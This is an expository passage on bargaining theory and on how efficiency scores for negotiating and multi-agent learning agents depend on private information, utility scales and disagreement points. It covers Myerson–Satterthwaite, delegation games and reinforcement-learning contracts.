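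The proof compares the gains that trade creates with the gains the traders must receive to be honest. Let both values be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, measured in hundreds of dollars. A seller with value $s$ can pretend that the object is worth slightly more, $s + \epsilon$. This seller would then sell as often, and at the same prices, as someone whose value really was $s + \epsilon$, but would gain $\epsilon$ more on each sale. To remove the temptation, the procedure has to give the seller at least that much extra for being honest. If every worthwhile trade takes place, a seller with value $t$ sells with probability $1 - t$. Adding up the extra amounts from $s$ to 1 gives an expected gain of at least

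$$\int_s^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-s)^2}{2},$$

which averages 1/6 over all sellers. The same argument gives buyers an average of at least 1/6. Honesty therefore requires 1/3 in total, but trade creates only 1/6. The missing 1/6 is the smallest outside subsidy that would make full efficiency possible.

Efficient trade can become possible when one of the theorem's conditions is dropped. If the seller's highest possible value is below the buyer's lowest, they can always trade at any fixed price between the two. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example with gaps between the possible values, the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is sometimes possible when the traders' wealth affects how much they want the object.

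The initial division of ownership also affects whether an efficient trade is possible. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000), a review of the field, describes two partners who jointly own an asset and want one of them to buy the other out. If their valuations are uniformly distributed, an efficient procedure exists as long as neither owns more than 78.9 percent. Divided ownership helps because a partner who might either buy or sell has less reason to consistently overstate or understate the asset's value.

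### The best the traders can do

Suppose the traders exchange the object only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $k$. In the uniform case, the expected gain from trade is then $(1-k)^2(1+2k)/6$, and the traders must together expect to gain at least $(1-k)^3/3$ to report their values honestly. The gain from trade is large enough when $k$ is at least 1/4. At $k = 1/4$, the expected gain is 9/64, about 84 percent of the 1/6 that fully efficient trade would produce. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other rule does better.

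This best rule misses 44 percent of worthwhile trades but loses only 16 percent of the possible gains, because the trades it misses are the least valuable. An evaluator who counts failed deals will therefore judge the rule much more harshly than one who adds up the lost value.

A simple auction can reach this limit. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a procedure in which the buyer and seller submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a seller with value $s$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and a buyer with value $b$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{12}$.

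The seller's asking prices are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. To check the buyer's best response, suppose the buyer raises an offer $x$ slightly. Each additional trade is worth $b - x$ to the buyer, but the price of every trade the buyer would have made anyway rises by half the increase. The two effects balance when $b - x = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - \tfrac{1}{4})$, which gives the offer above. The buyer's offer is at least the seller's asking price exactly when $b - s$ is at least 1/4, so this equilibrium attains the best possible result.

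A seller who values the good at 40 dollars asks for 51.67, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers 48.33, so they don't trade. If they see both offers and know each other's strategies, they can work out that they are giving up a joint gain of 20 dollars. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that the auction requires traders to give up known gains in this way with probability 7/32. Two agents that accept every Pareto improvement would reopen the negotiation. But if they expected to renegotiate, they would have less to lose from exaggerating in their sealed offers, and the original equilibrium would no longer hold. Repeated games have a similar problem when players cancel punishments that hurt them both.

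### Three times at which to judge efficiency

*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) distinguishes definitions of efficiency by what the players know when their welfare is measured.

- *Ex ante* means before either trader knows their own value. A procedure is efficient if no other raises one trader's expected gain without lowering the other's.
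- *Interim* means when each trader knows only their own value. A procedure is efficient if no other is better for a trader with some possible value and worse for none.
- *Ex post* means when all values are known. The outcome is efficient if the object ends up with whoever values it more.

At each stage, the evaluator can compare a procedure with every alternative or only with those that give the traders a reason to be honest. This makes six definitions in all.

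Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, illustrates the difference with an object worth 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. Setting the price halfway between their stated values would be efficient if both were honest. But if the buyer is honest, a seller with value 0 expects 30 dollars from honesty and 45 from claiming a value of 80, so the plan fails because the seller gains by lying.

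The table compares three rules under which traders have no incentive to lie about their values. An "eager" trader is a seller with value 0 or a buyer with value 100, and the others are "reluctant". Two eager traders always trade.

| Chance of trade if only one trader is eager | Share of possible gains | Eager trader expects | Reluctant trader expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 95% | $33.33 | $0 |
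| 5/8 | 89% | $28.13 | $3.13 |
| 1/2 | 86% | $25.00 | $5.00 |

All three rules are interim efficient among those that make honesty worthwhile, because switching from one to another always hurts either eager or reluctant traders. Only the rule with a 5/6 chance of trade is also ex ante efficient, and none guarantees an ex post efficient outcome. Myerson's generalization of Nash's bargaining solution selects the rule with a 1/2 chance of trade, so two agents could follow a respectable fairness principle and still obtain only 86 percent of the possible gains.

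An observer who knows both traders' values and counts every failed trade as a mistake is applying the ex post standard without allowing for incentives. No procedure available to the traders could have met that standard.

### Delay and refusal as signals

Ausubel and colleagues use private information to explain why strikes and lawsuits happen even though both sides would be better off agreeing to the same terms at the start. A buyer's claim that they can't pay more isn't credible, because every buyer wants the seller to believe it. Refusing an offer is more informative, because an eager buyer loses more from the delay than a reluctant one does.

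Suppose a seller asks for 60 dollars now and will ask for 40 in the next round, and a round of delay halves the value of any agreement. A buyer who values the object at 90 accepts, because accepting now gains 30 and waiting gains the equivalent of 25. A buyer who values it at 70 refuses, because accepting now gains 10 and waiting gains the equivalent of 15. A buyer who values it at 80 gains the same either way, so the seller can infer from a refusal that the buyer's value is no higher than 80. If delay did not reduce the value of an agreement, both buyers would refuse and the seller would learn nothing.

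Cramton (1984) found that bargainers reveal information gradually, and faster when delay hurts them more. The theorem still applies to gradual bargaining if both sides discount the future at the same rate, because delay then reduces the value of trade just as a chance of no trade would. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that the same limits hold, including the 84 percent limit in the uniform case.

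Delay in reaching agreement is weak evidence of hostility when values are private. It is harder to excuse when both sides know all the payoffs, because players with that knowledge agree immediately in Rubinstein's alternating-offers model.

### What people do when they can talk

In eight experiments on bargaining by sealed offers, reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, Radner and Schotter (1989) found that participants obtained a large part of the possible gains and that their offers broadly followed the theory's linear equilibrium.

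*How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that participants who could talk before making their offers exceeded the efficiency of the best equilibrium, especially when they talked face to face. Pairs often agreed on a single price that reflected both values. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003) compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication, and studied how one person's disclosure leads the other to reciprocate.

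Conversation alone does not explain these results, because the theorem covers procedures with any amount of it. Pairs can beat the bound only if at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails, most likely the assumption that people lie whenever it benefits them. The effect of honesty is easy to calculate for the sealed-offer auction with uniform values.

| Behavior | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
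|---|---|---|---|
| Both offer their true values | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Seller is honest, buyer makes the best reply | 67% | 22% | 89% |
| Both follow the linear equilibrium | 42% | 42% | 84% |

The percentages are shares of the gains under full efficiency. A buyer's best reply to an honest seller is to offer two thirds of the buyer's own value. The payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, since both traders do better when both are honest than when both exaggerate, but each gains by exaggerating while the other is honest. Honesty is thus a separate cooperative disposition. A test of whether an agent accepts Pareto improvements does not measure it, because an agent can accept every profitable offer and still lie about its limit to get better ones.

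However, adding honest traders does not always help everyone trade. Possajennikov and Saran (2023), in *(In)efficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, consider sealed offers where the seller's value is 10 or 70 and the buyer's is 30 or 90. Full efficiency is possible if a seller with value 10 and a buyer with value 30 both name 30, while a seller with value 70 and a buyer with value 90 both name 70. But if some sellers honestly ask for 10, a buyer with value 30 can offer 10 instead of 30, which raises the buyer's gain from trading with an honest seller from 10 to 20. The buyer gives up only trades at a price of 30, which brought no gain. Sellers who ask for 30 lose those trades, so the fully efficient equilibrium disappears.

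In their experiment, Possajennikov and Saran sometimes replaced a participant's partner with a computer that always offered its true value. Efficiency did not fall, and in some settings it rose. The increase came entirely from the computers' truthful offers, since people bluffed about as much as before. Asking participants to state their values, rather than name prices, made some of them more honest, but not enough to change efficiency.

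Other evidence on honesty is mixed. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes people who kept shading their offers even when honesty was their best strategy. But *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* argues that when people dislike lying, a procedure that works only if everyone is honest can outperform one designed for people who lie whenever it benefits them.

Communication also helps in real markets. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting buyers and sellers attach messages to their offers on its desktop version but not in its mobile app. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* used this difference to estimate that messages reduced failed negotiations by 14 percent among people who used them because of the change. The effect took time to appear, which suggests that regular traders had to learn what to write. The researchers could not see the traders' true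 limits, so the result is better evidence that messages help than that they make people honest.

### If agents can verify each other's values

To restore efficiency, the traders need proof that each other's reports are true. Myerson's plan of splitting the difference would then work, since a seller with value 0 could no longer claim a value of 80. A trusted mediator alone is not enough, because the theorem holds even with one.

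Some traders might still object to splitting the difference between verified values. In the uniform case, a seller with value 0 expects only 0.25 from this arrangement but 0.28 from the sealed-offer auction. Sellers with values below about 0.15 all prefer the auction, as do buyers with values above about 0.85, because they benefit most from hiding how eager they are. Verified trade creates more value in total, so although an even split leaves these traders worse off, the traders could arrange other payments that leave everyone better off than in the auction.

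Verification can also shift the surplus to one side. A seller who knows the buyer's value and can make a final offer can demand almost the entire surplus, like the proposer in an ultimatum game. An agent that refuses to disclose its principal's limit may therefore be protecting its principal's share rather than trying to deceive.

Software agents might be able to show each other their instructions, as in games where programs read each other's code. This would prove what limit a principal gave its agent, but not that it was the principal's true limit. A seller who would accept 40 dollars can tell an agent to accept nothing below 52, and the agent can then truthfully report 52 as its limit.

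### A benchmark the agents could have reached

An evaluator should compare agents with the best result they could have obtained given what they knew. In the uniform case, this means dividing their average gain by 9/64 rather than 1/6. A pair that obtains 84 percent of the full gains scores 100 percent, and a pair that obtains 63 percent scores about 75 percent. The evaluator needs many negotiations to make this comparison, because a single failure to trade over a 20-dollar gap is what the best procedure would produce. Liang and Xu apply a similar idea when they compare language models with a Bayesian equilibrium, in which the players update their beliefs as they bargain.

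The benchmark assumes that the agents are self-interested, lie when it benefits them, and know the distributions from which each other's values are drawn but cannot verify the values themselves. Honest agents can exceed it, so a score above 100 percent may be a sign of honesty.

It also assumes that the agents coordinate on a good equilibrium. According to *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), the efficiency of equilibria in the uniform auction ranges from the best attainable level down to zero. If the buyer always offers 0 and the seller always asks for 1, they never trade, yet neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The pair can't blame this failure on private information, because another equilibrium would have been better for both.

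An evaluator who does not know the exact distributions can use a fixed price as a more modest standard. Each trader accepts or refuses the price, so neither can improve it by lying. In the uniform case, a price of 1/2 obtains 75 percent of the full gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can limit the loss to at most half of the full gains whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

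An evaluator can also run the same negotiations twice, once with private values and once with both agents knowing both values. If a pair closes every worthwhile deal when values are known and misses only deals with small gains when they are private, its failures are the kind that private information makes unavoidable. If it still misses worthwhile deals when values are known, private information cannot be the reason for those failures.

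## How efficiency scores depend on the scale of utilities

Because two traders' gains are both in dollars, an evaluator can say that the traders obtained 84 percent of the possible gains. If payoffs are utilities with no common unit, rescaling one player's utilities can change this percentage without changing which outcomes are efficient. It can even reverse which of two pairs of agents seems closer to the Pareto frontier.

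### A reversal

Suppose two pairs of agents play the same game. Both players get 0 if they disagree, and the efficient outcomes are (10, 0), (8, 6), (0, 10) and lotteries between neighboring ones. Pair A reaches (6, 2) and pair B reaches (2, 5). If a pair's score is its total utility divided by the largest possible total, 14, then A scores 8/14, or 57 percent, and B scores 7/14, or 50 percent.

Doubling player 2's utilities leaves that player's preferences unchanged. The efficient outcomes become (10, 0), (8, 12) and (0, 20), pair A's outcome becomes (6, 4), and pair B's becomes (2, 10). The largest total is now 20, so A scores 10/20 and B scores 12/20. The ranking of the two pairs has reversed, although the players' behavior is the same.

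Neither (6, 2) nor (2, 5) dominates the other, so ranking them by their totals depends on an exchange rate between the players' units. Player 1 gets four more units in (6, 2) and player 2 gets three more in (2, 5), so (2, 5) has the higher total whenever a unit for player 2 counts for more than 4/3 of a unit for player 1.

### Four measures of closeness

In the table, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the players' gains over the disagreement point. A smaller distance is better, while higher values are better for the other three scores.

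| Score | Formula | A, B | A, B with player 2's utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest total | $(g_1 + g_2)$ / largest feasible $(g_1 + g_2)$ | 0.57, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.60 |
| Distance to the frontier | length of the shortest straight line to an efficient point | 3.16, 3.58 | 3.29, 5.66 |
| Share of the largest Nash product | $g_1 g_2$ / largest feasible $g_1 g_2$ | 0.25, 0.21 | 0.25, 0.21 |
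| Proportional score | $1/t$, where $t$ is the largest number that keeps $(t g_1, t g_2)$ feasible | 0.67, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.60 |

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) use a share of the largest total, which they call the efficiency ratio. Their formula divides one sum of valuations by another without subtracting what the agents would get from no deal, which they check separately. Such a ratio also depends on where each utility function has its zero. If we add 100 to all of player 1's utilities, A scores 95 percent, B scores 94 percent, and walking away scores 88 percent. Subtracting the disagreement payoffs removes this dependence, but the score still depends on the choice of units. The score also measures more than efficiency, since the efficient outcome (0, 10) gets 71 percent on the original scale and 100 percent after the doubling.

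Straight-line distance to the frontier needs no disagreement point and is zero for every efficient outcome. Doubling player 2's utilities leaves A closer to the frontier, but halving them puts B closer, at 1.94 against A's 2.43. Halving them also widens A's lead in the share of the largest total, to 64 percent against B's 41 percent. Scaling down player 2's utilities makes player 2's gains count for less in the total, but it also shortens player 2's losses on the graph, which make up most of B's shortfall.

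Multiplying one player's gains by a constant multiplies every Nash product by the same constant, so each outcome's share of the largest product stays the same. However, the efficient outcome (10, 0) scores zero, the same as no agreement. A low score can therefore mean either waste or a lopsided division. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes a term of this type in its benchmark for language-model traders. If the buyer and seller receive fractions $r_b$ and $r_s$ of the largest joint surplus, the term is $4 r_b r_s$. It equals 0.36 when they split the whole surplus 90–10, and also when they waste 40 percent and split the rest evenly.

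The proportional score is based on how much both players' gains can grow by the same factor before they reach the frontier. Pair A's gains can grow by a factor of 1.5, to (9, 3), and pair B's by a factor of 5/3, to about (3.3, 8.3). The units cancel because the formula compares each player's gain only with that same player's gain at the frontier. The score is 1 for any efficient outcome in which both players gain, however they divide the surplus.

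Like the egalitarian rule, this score can stay the same when only one player gains, so (1, 1) may get a perfect score even when (2, 1) is available. An evaluator has to check for such cases separately.

The two scores that do not depend on units still depend on the disagreement point. If player 2 would lose five units without an agreement, the proportional scores become 0.71 for A and 0.73 for B. If player 1 would lose five units instead, B has the larger Nash product, 35 to A's 22. Guessing the disagreement point can therefore reverse a ranking as easily as picking arbitrary units.

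Clyman (1995), in *Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations*, argues that every possible measure of joint performance scores particular divisions highest in some negotiations. Negotiators who want a high score then have a reason to act against their own interests.

### Putting utilities on a common scale

An evaluator who wants to add payoffs or measure distances can normalize the payoffs first. Each normalization method treats some quantity as equal for both players, and so assumes how much one player's gains count relative to the other's.

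| Method | What it treats as equal |
|---|---|
| Own range | The difference between each player's worst and best outcomes |
| Worst to best feasible deal | The difference between each player's worst and best possible agreements |
| Money | One dollar to either player |
| Unit variance | The typical spread of each player's payoffs around their average |

Rescaling each agent's payoffs by that agent's own range before adding them gives a version of relative utilitarianism. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that this rescaling stops agents from overshadowing others by reporting enormous utilities. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives relative utilitarianism from axioms and lists six earlier derivations.

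But dividing by each player's payoff range can let outcomes that nobody would choose affect the scores. In the reversal example, both players' payoffs run from 0 to 10, so the method leaves A ahead. If the game also allows a disaster worth (−10, 0), player 1's range doubles, so each unit of player 1's gain counts half as much. The scores become 50 percent for A and 60 percent for B, the same as when we doubled player 2's utilities.

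*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) instead normalizes each person's utility over the Pareto frontier, so adding a dominated outcome like this has no effect. Adding an extreme efficient outcome still has an effect. For example, adding (11, −10) would double player 2's range, even though player 2 would never agree to it.

**Worst to best feasible deal.** *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) simulates car sales with ten contract terms and scales each side's utility from 0 for its worst feasible contract to 1 for its best. It then adds the two sides' utilities and measures distances to the frontier and to Nash's bargaining solution. This scaling treats a buyer who barely cares which contract they get as having as much at stake as a seller whose livelihood depends on it. It also sets the walk-away point at the worst contract, so an agent counts as gaining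 from almost any agreement. A real buyer with another dealer nearby would have a higher walk-away point and gain less from the same contract.

Liu, Gu and colleagues give every contract term a monetary value. The price then affects only how the total is split, while terms such as delivery speed can change the total itself. Adding the two sides' dollar values assumes that a dollar matters equally to both, which is doubtful for a poor tenant and a rich landlord. Adding them is easier to defend when the agents can pay each other, because they can then split a larger total so that both gain.

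**Unit variance.** *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) objects that a player's range depends only on their best and worst outcomes. Suppose four possible deals are worth 0, 0, 1 and 1 to player 1 and 0, ½, ½ and 1 to player 2. Both players have the same range, but player 1's payoffs are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.50 against 0.35. Dividing each player's payoffs by their standard deviation gives both players unit variance, and makes the difference between player 2's best and worst deals count 1.41 times as much as player 1's.

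The aim is to give each side an "equal say", so that a player who sees every deal as either wonderful or terrible does not dominate. The paper defends the method tentatively and mainly discusses uncertainty between moral theories, but says its arguments are relevant to comparisons between people too. Calculating the variance also requires a probability for every outcome. If an evaluator treats all listed contracts as equally likely, listing the same contract in five colors gives it five times the weight.

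An evaluator with many games must also decide whether to normalize utilities within each game or across all of them. Suppose two players divide two items, one in each game. The first item is worth 10 to player 1 and 100 to player 2, and the second is worth 100 to player 1 and 10 to player 2. Giving each player the item they value more gives both players 100, and the opposite allocation gives both 10. If the evaluator rescales each game from 0 to 1, whoever gets the item scores 1 and the other player scores 0, so both allocations have the same total score even though one is worth ten times as much to each player. Normalizing across games preserves this difference, but the evaluator must then know how much is at stake for each player in every game.

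### Delegation games

The scale problem becomes more serious when agents act for other people, because there are then two sets of utilities. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act. Each outcome gives every agent $i$ a utility $u_i$ and its principal a utility $\hat{u}_i$. The paper separates control (how well each agent serves its own principal) from cooperation (how well the agents work together), and divides each into alignment and capability.

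They first normalize every utility function:

$$\tilde{u}_i = \frac{u_i - c_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \lVert u_i - c_i \rVert.$$

Here $c_i$ is a central value and $m_i$ is the magnitude of the utilities after subtracting $c_i$. In the experiments, $c_i$ is the average payoff over all outcomes and $m_i$ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences from that average. This is unit-variance normalization, apart from a factor that is the same for every player. Two utility functions have the same normalized form exactly when they represent the same preferences.

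*Individual alignment* is one minus half the distance between an agent's normalized utilities and its principal's. It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. *Individual capability* measures where an agent's strategy falls on a scale from its worst reply to its best.

*Collective alignment* compares each agent with a hypothetical agent that cares only about the group's total:

$$\mathrm{CA} = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\,\lVert \mu - \tilde{u}_i \rVert, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_i m_i \tilde{u}_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

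Agents whose utilities have a larger magnitude therefore count for more.

*Collective capability* measures how far the agents get beyond what they would achieve by acting separately. Let $w$ be their average payoff, $w_\star$ the highest possible average, and $w_0$ the average in the worst Nash equilibrium. For agents that are individually fully capable, collective capability is the largest $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for which they are sure to achieve

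$$w \geq w_0 + \delta\,(w_\star - w_0).$$

For less capable agents, the first $w_0$ becomes the average in the worst approximate equilibrium that their mistakes allow.

Sourbut and colleagues illustrate these measures with two self-driving cars that each choose a route and face congestion if they choose the same one. The cars' own payoffs are as follows.

| | Autobahn | Beachfront |
|---|---|---|
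| **Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium has a total payoff of 6, while the largest possible total is 8. Fully capable cars that achieve a total of 7 have a collective capability of 0.5. To calculate collective alignment, the researchers subtract the midpoint of each car's payoff range from its payoffs and use the largest remaining payoff as that car's magnitude. This gives a collective alignment of 1/3.

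Both collective measures depend on the units of utility. Doubling the second car's payoffs raises collective alignment from 0.33 to 0.41 and has a larger effect on collective capability. When the first car takes the Autobahn and the second takes the Beachfront, the outcome (6, 2) has the largest total, so collective capability is 1. After the doubling, this outcome becomes (6, 4), the equilibrium is (3, 6) and the largest total is 14, at (2, 12). Collective capability falls to (10 − 9)/(14 − 9), or 0.2, even though the cars took the same routes and the outcome is still efficient.

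### Perfect agents and the wrong efficient point

Proposition 3 of the paper concerns agents with perfect individual and collective capability, which maximize their own total payoff. If these agents are also perfectly aligned with their principals, the outcome is Pareto-efficient for the principals. But it is certain to maximize the principals' total payoff only if the ratio $\hat{m}_i / m_i$ is the same for every principal-agent pair, where $\hat{m}_i$ is the magnitude of principal $i$'s utilities and $m_i$ is the magnitude of agent $i$'s.

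Perfect alignment means $u_i = a_i \hat{u}_i + b_i$ with $a_i$ positive. Suppose an outcome maximizes the agents' total utility. A Pareto improvement for the principals would raise that total further, which is impossible, so no such improvement exists. If every $a_i$ is the same, the agents' total is a rescaled version of the principals' total, so the same outcomes maximize both.

Suppose two principals face the efficient outcomes (10, 0), (8, 6) and (0, 10), and their agents choose the outcome with the highest total utility for the agents. If the agents have the same utilities as their principals, they choose (8, 6). If the second agent's utilities are three times its principal's, the agents' totals are 10, 26 and 30, so they choose (0, 10). The principals' total falls from 14 to 10 and the first principal gets nothing, although each agent has exactly its principal's preferences. The agents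 still choose (8, 6) if the second agent's utilities are between 1/3 and 2 times its principal's.

In the car example, alignment is also imperfect, at 1/3 for the first car and 5/6 for the second. When the cars' total is 7 out of 8, their passengers' total can range from 5.5 to 9.1 out of 10.

Sourbut and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall short of its maximum. The limit combines the effects of misalignment, individual mistakes, poor collective capability and mismatched scales. Mismatched scales have no effect when all the agents have the same preferences. High collective alignment alone does not guarantee high welfare. In one family of games, it approaches 1 while the only equilibrium loses nearly all the possible welfare, even with perfect control.

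In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, the principals did better as each of the four measures rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from a sample of outcomes. To estimate capabilities, the researchers had to assume that no utility was negative and that they could observe the agents acting both separately and together. Their estimate of collective capability divides the lowest observed average payoff by the highest, so it too depends on the scale of utilities.

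The researchers acknowledge that adding up artificial agents' utilities may have no clear meaning. They suggest taking the weights from the principals' instructions or from exchange rates between goods, whether or not those are fair. A Pareto improvement raises the total under any positive weights, so the choice of weights matters only when one side gains and the other loses. An evaluator who is unsure of the weights can report the range of weights over which a ranking holds. For example, pair A has a higher weighted total payoff than pair B whenever the weight on player 2's utility is less than 4/3 of the weight on player 1's.

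## Total return and Pareto efficiency in multi-agent reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several such programs in a shared environment, where each one's reward depends on what the others do.

An agent's *return* is the reward it collects over a whole episode. Researchers often call agents cooperative when the sum of their returns is high, and sometimes describe the same result as Pareto-efficient, but these are different objectives. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) suggests that learning algorithms should converge to a Pareto-efficient equilibrium wherever one exists. He treats convergence to the equilibrium with the highest welfare as a stronger requirement, which agents with different ideas of fairness may find very hard to meet. But an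 equilibrium with the highest total is not always efficient. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so it has the highest total of any equilibrium, even though both players would get more if they both cooperated.

### Weighted sums and dents in the frontier

Suppose we give each player $i$ a positive weight $w_i$ and choose the feasible outcome with the largest value of $\sum_i w_i u_i$. This outcome is Pareto efficient, because any Pareto improvement on it would raise the sum. The ordinary total is the case where all weights are equal. The weights have to be positive, because with a weight of zero on player 2, (2, 1) would score as well as (2, 2).

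The converse is false, since some efficient outcomes do not maximize any weighted sum. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma is 7 and the players cannot randomize, the efficient outcomes are (7, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 7). With weights $w$ and $1 - w$, their sums are $7w$, 3 and $7(1 - w)$. The larger of the first and last sums is always at least 3.5, so mutual cooperation never maximizes the weighted sum. On a graph of the efficient frontier, (3, 3) lies below the line joining the other two points.

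If the players can randomize together, (3, 3) is no longer efficient. With lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, the set of achievable expected returns is convex, and every efficient point maximizes some weighted sum of the players' expected returns, with all weights positive.

Even then, the weights may not single out the point a designer wants. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, weights of 1 and 2 give every lottery between the two concerts the same score of 6. Any other ratio makes one of the concerts the unique maximum, so no weights single out a fair coin toss. Maximizing the Nash product does select the coin toss, and it also selects (3, 3) in the example with the dent.

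### A maximum that one player would refuse

Suppose disagreement gives (0, 0) and the players can agree on either (10, −1) or (4, 4). Both agreements are Pareto efficient. The first has the larger total, 9 against 8, but player 2 would rather have no agreement than accept it. If the players can agree to a lottery between the two, player 2 will accept at most an 80 percent chance of the first, which gives expected payoffs of (8.8, 0).

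Escape Room, one of the games in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), has the same structure. In the five-agent version, an agent loses 1 for pulling a lever. If at least three agents pull it at the same time, a door opens and each agent at the door gets 10. The largest total is 17, when three agents pull the lever and two leave. The three who pull it get −1 each, which is worse than the 0 they would have got if nobody had done anything.

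Taking turns would give each agent an average of 3.4 per episode, which is a Pareto improvement on doing nothing. Several of the learning methods reached the group optimum of 17, but the same agents took the penalty for the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then gave the agents a running record of how well everyone had done in earlier episodes. This spread the penalty among the agents, but the group earned only about a quarter of the optimum because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was.

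### Payments and formal contracts

Enforceable payments remove the conflict between maximizing total return and Pareto efficiency. In the example above, player 1 can take the 10 and pay 5.5 to player 2, leaving each with 4.5 instead of the 4 they get from (4, 4). In general, the players can move from any outcome with a smaller total to one with the largest total and use payments to make everyone better off. Every efficient outcome then has the largest total, and the payments determine only how the players divide it. This works only if players can transfer payoffs to each other, as they can with money.

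*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) adds such payments to games between learning agents. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract that specifies how much reward agents will transfer to each other under stated conditions. If the others accept, the transfers are binding; otherwise, the agents play the original game.

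In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, player 1 could propose that player 2 pay 2 if both cooperate and 5 if only player 2 defects, and that player 1 pay 1 if only player 1 defects. The game then becomes:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 now does better by cooperating, whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best reply is to cooperate too. Player 2 loses nothing by accepting the contract, because it gets 1, the same as it would get from mutual defection without one. The total rises from 2 to 6, and player 1, who proposed the contract, keeps the entire gain, as in the ultimatum game.

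Haupt and colleagues prove that if agents can observe the full state and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes total return. They also show that a richer choice of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state.

Learning to use contracts is harder, because an agent cannot tell what a contract is worth until it has learned to play under it. So the researchers first trained agents to play under many randomly chosen contracts, then trained them to propose and accept contracts. They tested the method in simple one-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource, where contracts helped selfish agents reach higher total returns.

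In the traffic simulation, which was already in the earlier version, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), cars can let an ambulance merge ahead of them. This raises the total return but delays the cars, so giving way is a Pareto improvement only if the ambulance compensates them.

### The coco value

Whoever proposes a contract chooses how to divide the total payoff. The *coco value*, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced in 2013, is a proposed division for two players who can make binding agreements and pay each other. The name is short for "cooperative–competitive", because the calculation splits a game into two parts. In the common-interest part, each player gets the average of their payoffs, $(u_1 + u_2)/2$. In the competitive part, player 1 gets $(u_1 - u_2)/2$ and player 2 gets the negative of that amount. Adding the two parts gives back the original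 payoffs.

For asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the parts are as follows.

| Concerts chosen | Original payoffs | Common-interest part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Bach | 4, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Both Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Different concerts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The best outcome of the common-interest part gives each player 2.5. In the competitive part, player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by choosing Stravinsky but cannot hold player 1 below 0, so this part is worth 0 to each player. The coco value is therefore (2.5, 2.5). Both players go to Bach, which has the largest total, and player 1 pays 1.5 to player 2.

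A stronger fallback gives a player a larger share. If player 1 got 1 rather than 0 from a mismatch, the competitive part would be worth 0.5 to player 1 and −0.5 to player 2. The coco value would then be (3, 2), the same division that Nash's theory of threats gives for a total of 5 when the disagreement payoffs are 1 and 0.

Player 1 might not welcome the arrangement. Without payments, Nash's rule selects the coin toss, worth (3, 1.5). Moving from the coin toss to the coco value raises the total from 4.5 to 5, but player 1 loses 0.5. A payment of 0.75 would have made both players better off than the coin toss, with payoffs of (3.25, 1.75).

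In 2013, Sodomka, Hilliard, Littman and Greenwald built a learning algorithm, Coco-Q, that applies the coco value to games with many steps. The value is hard to extend to more than two players, because the axioms that define it for two players conflict with a mild extra condition in larger groups.

### How researchers score cooperation

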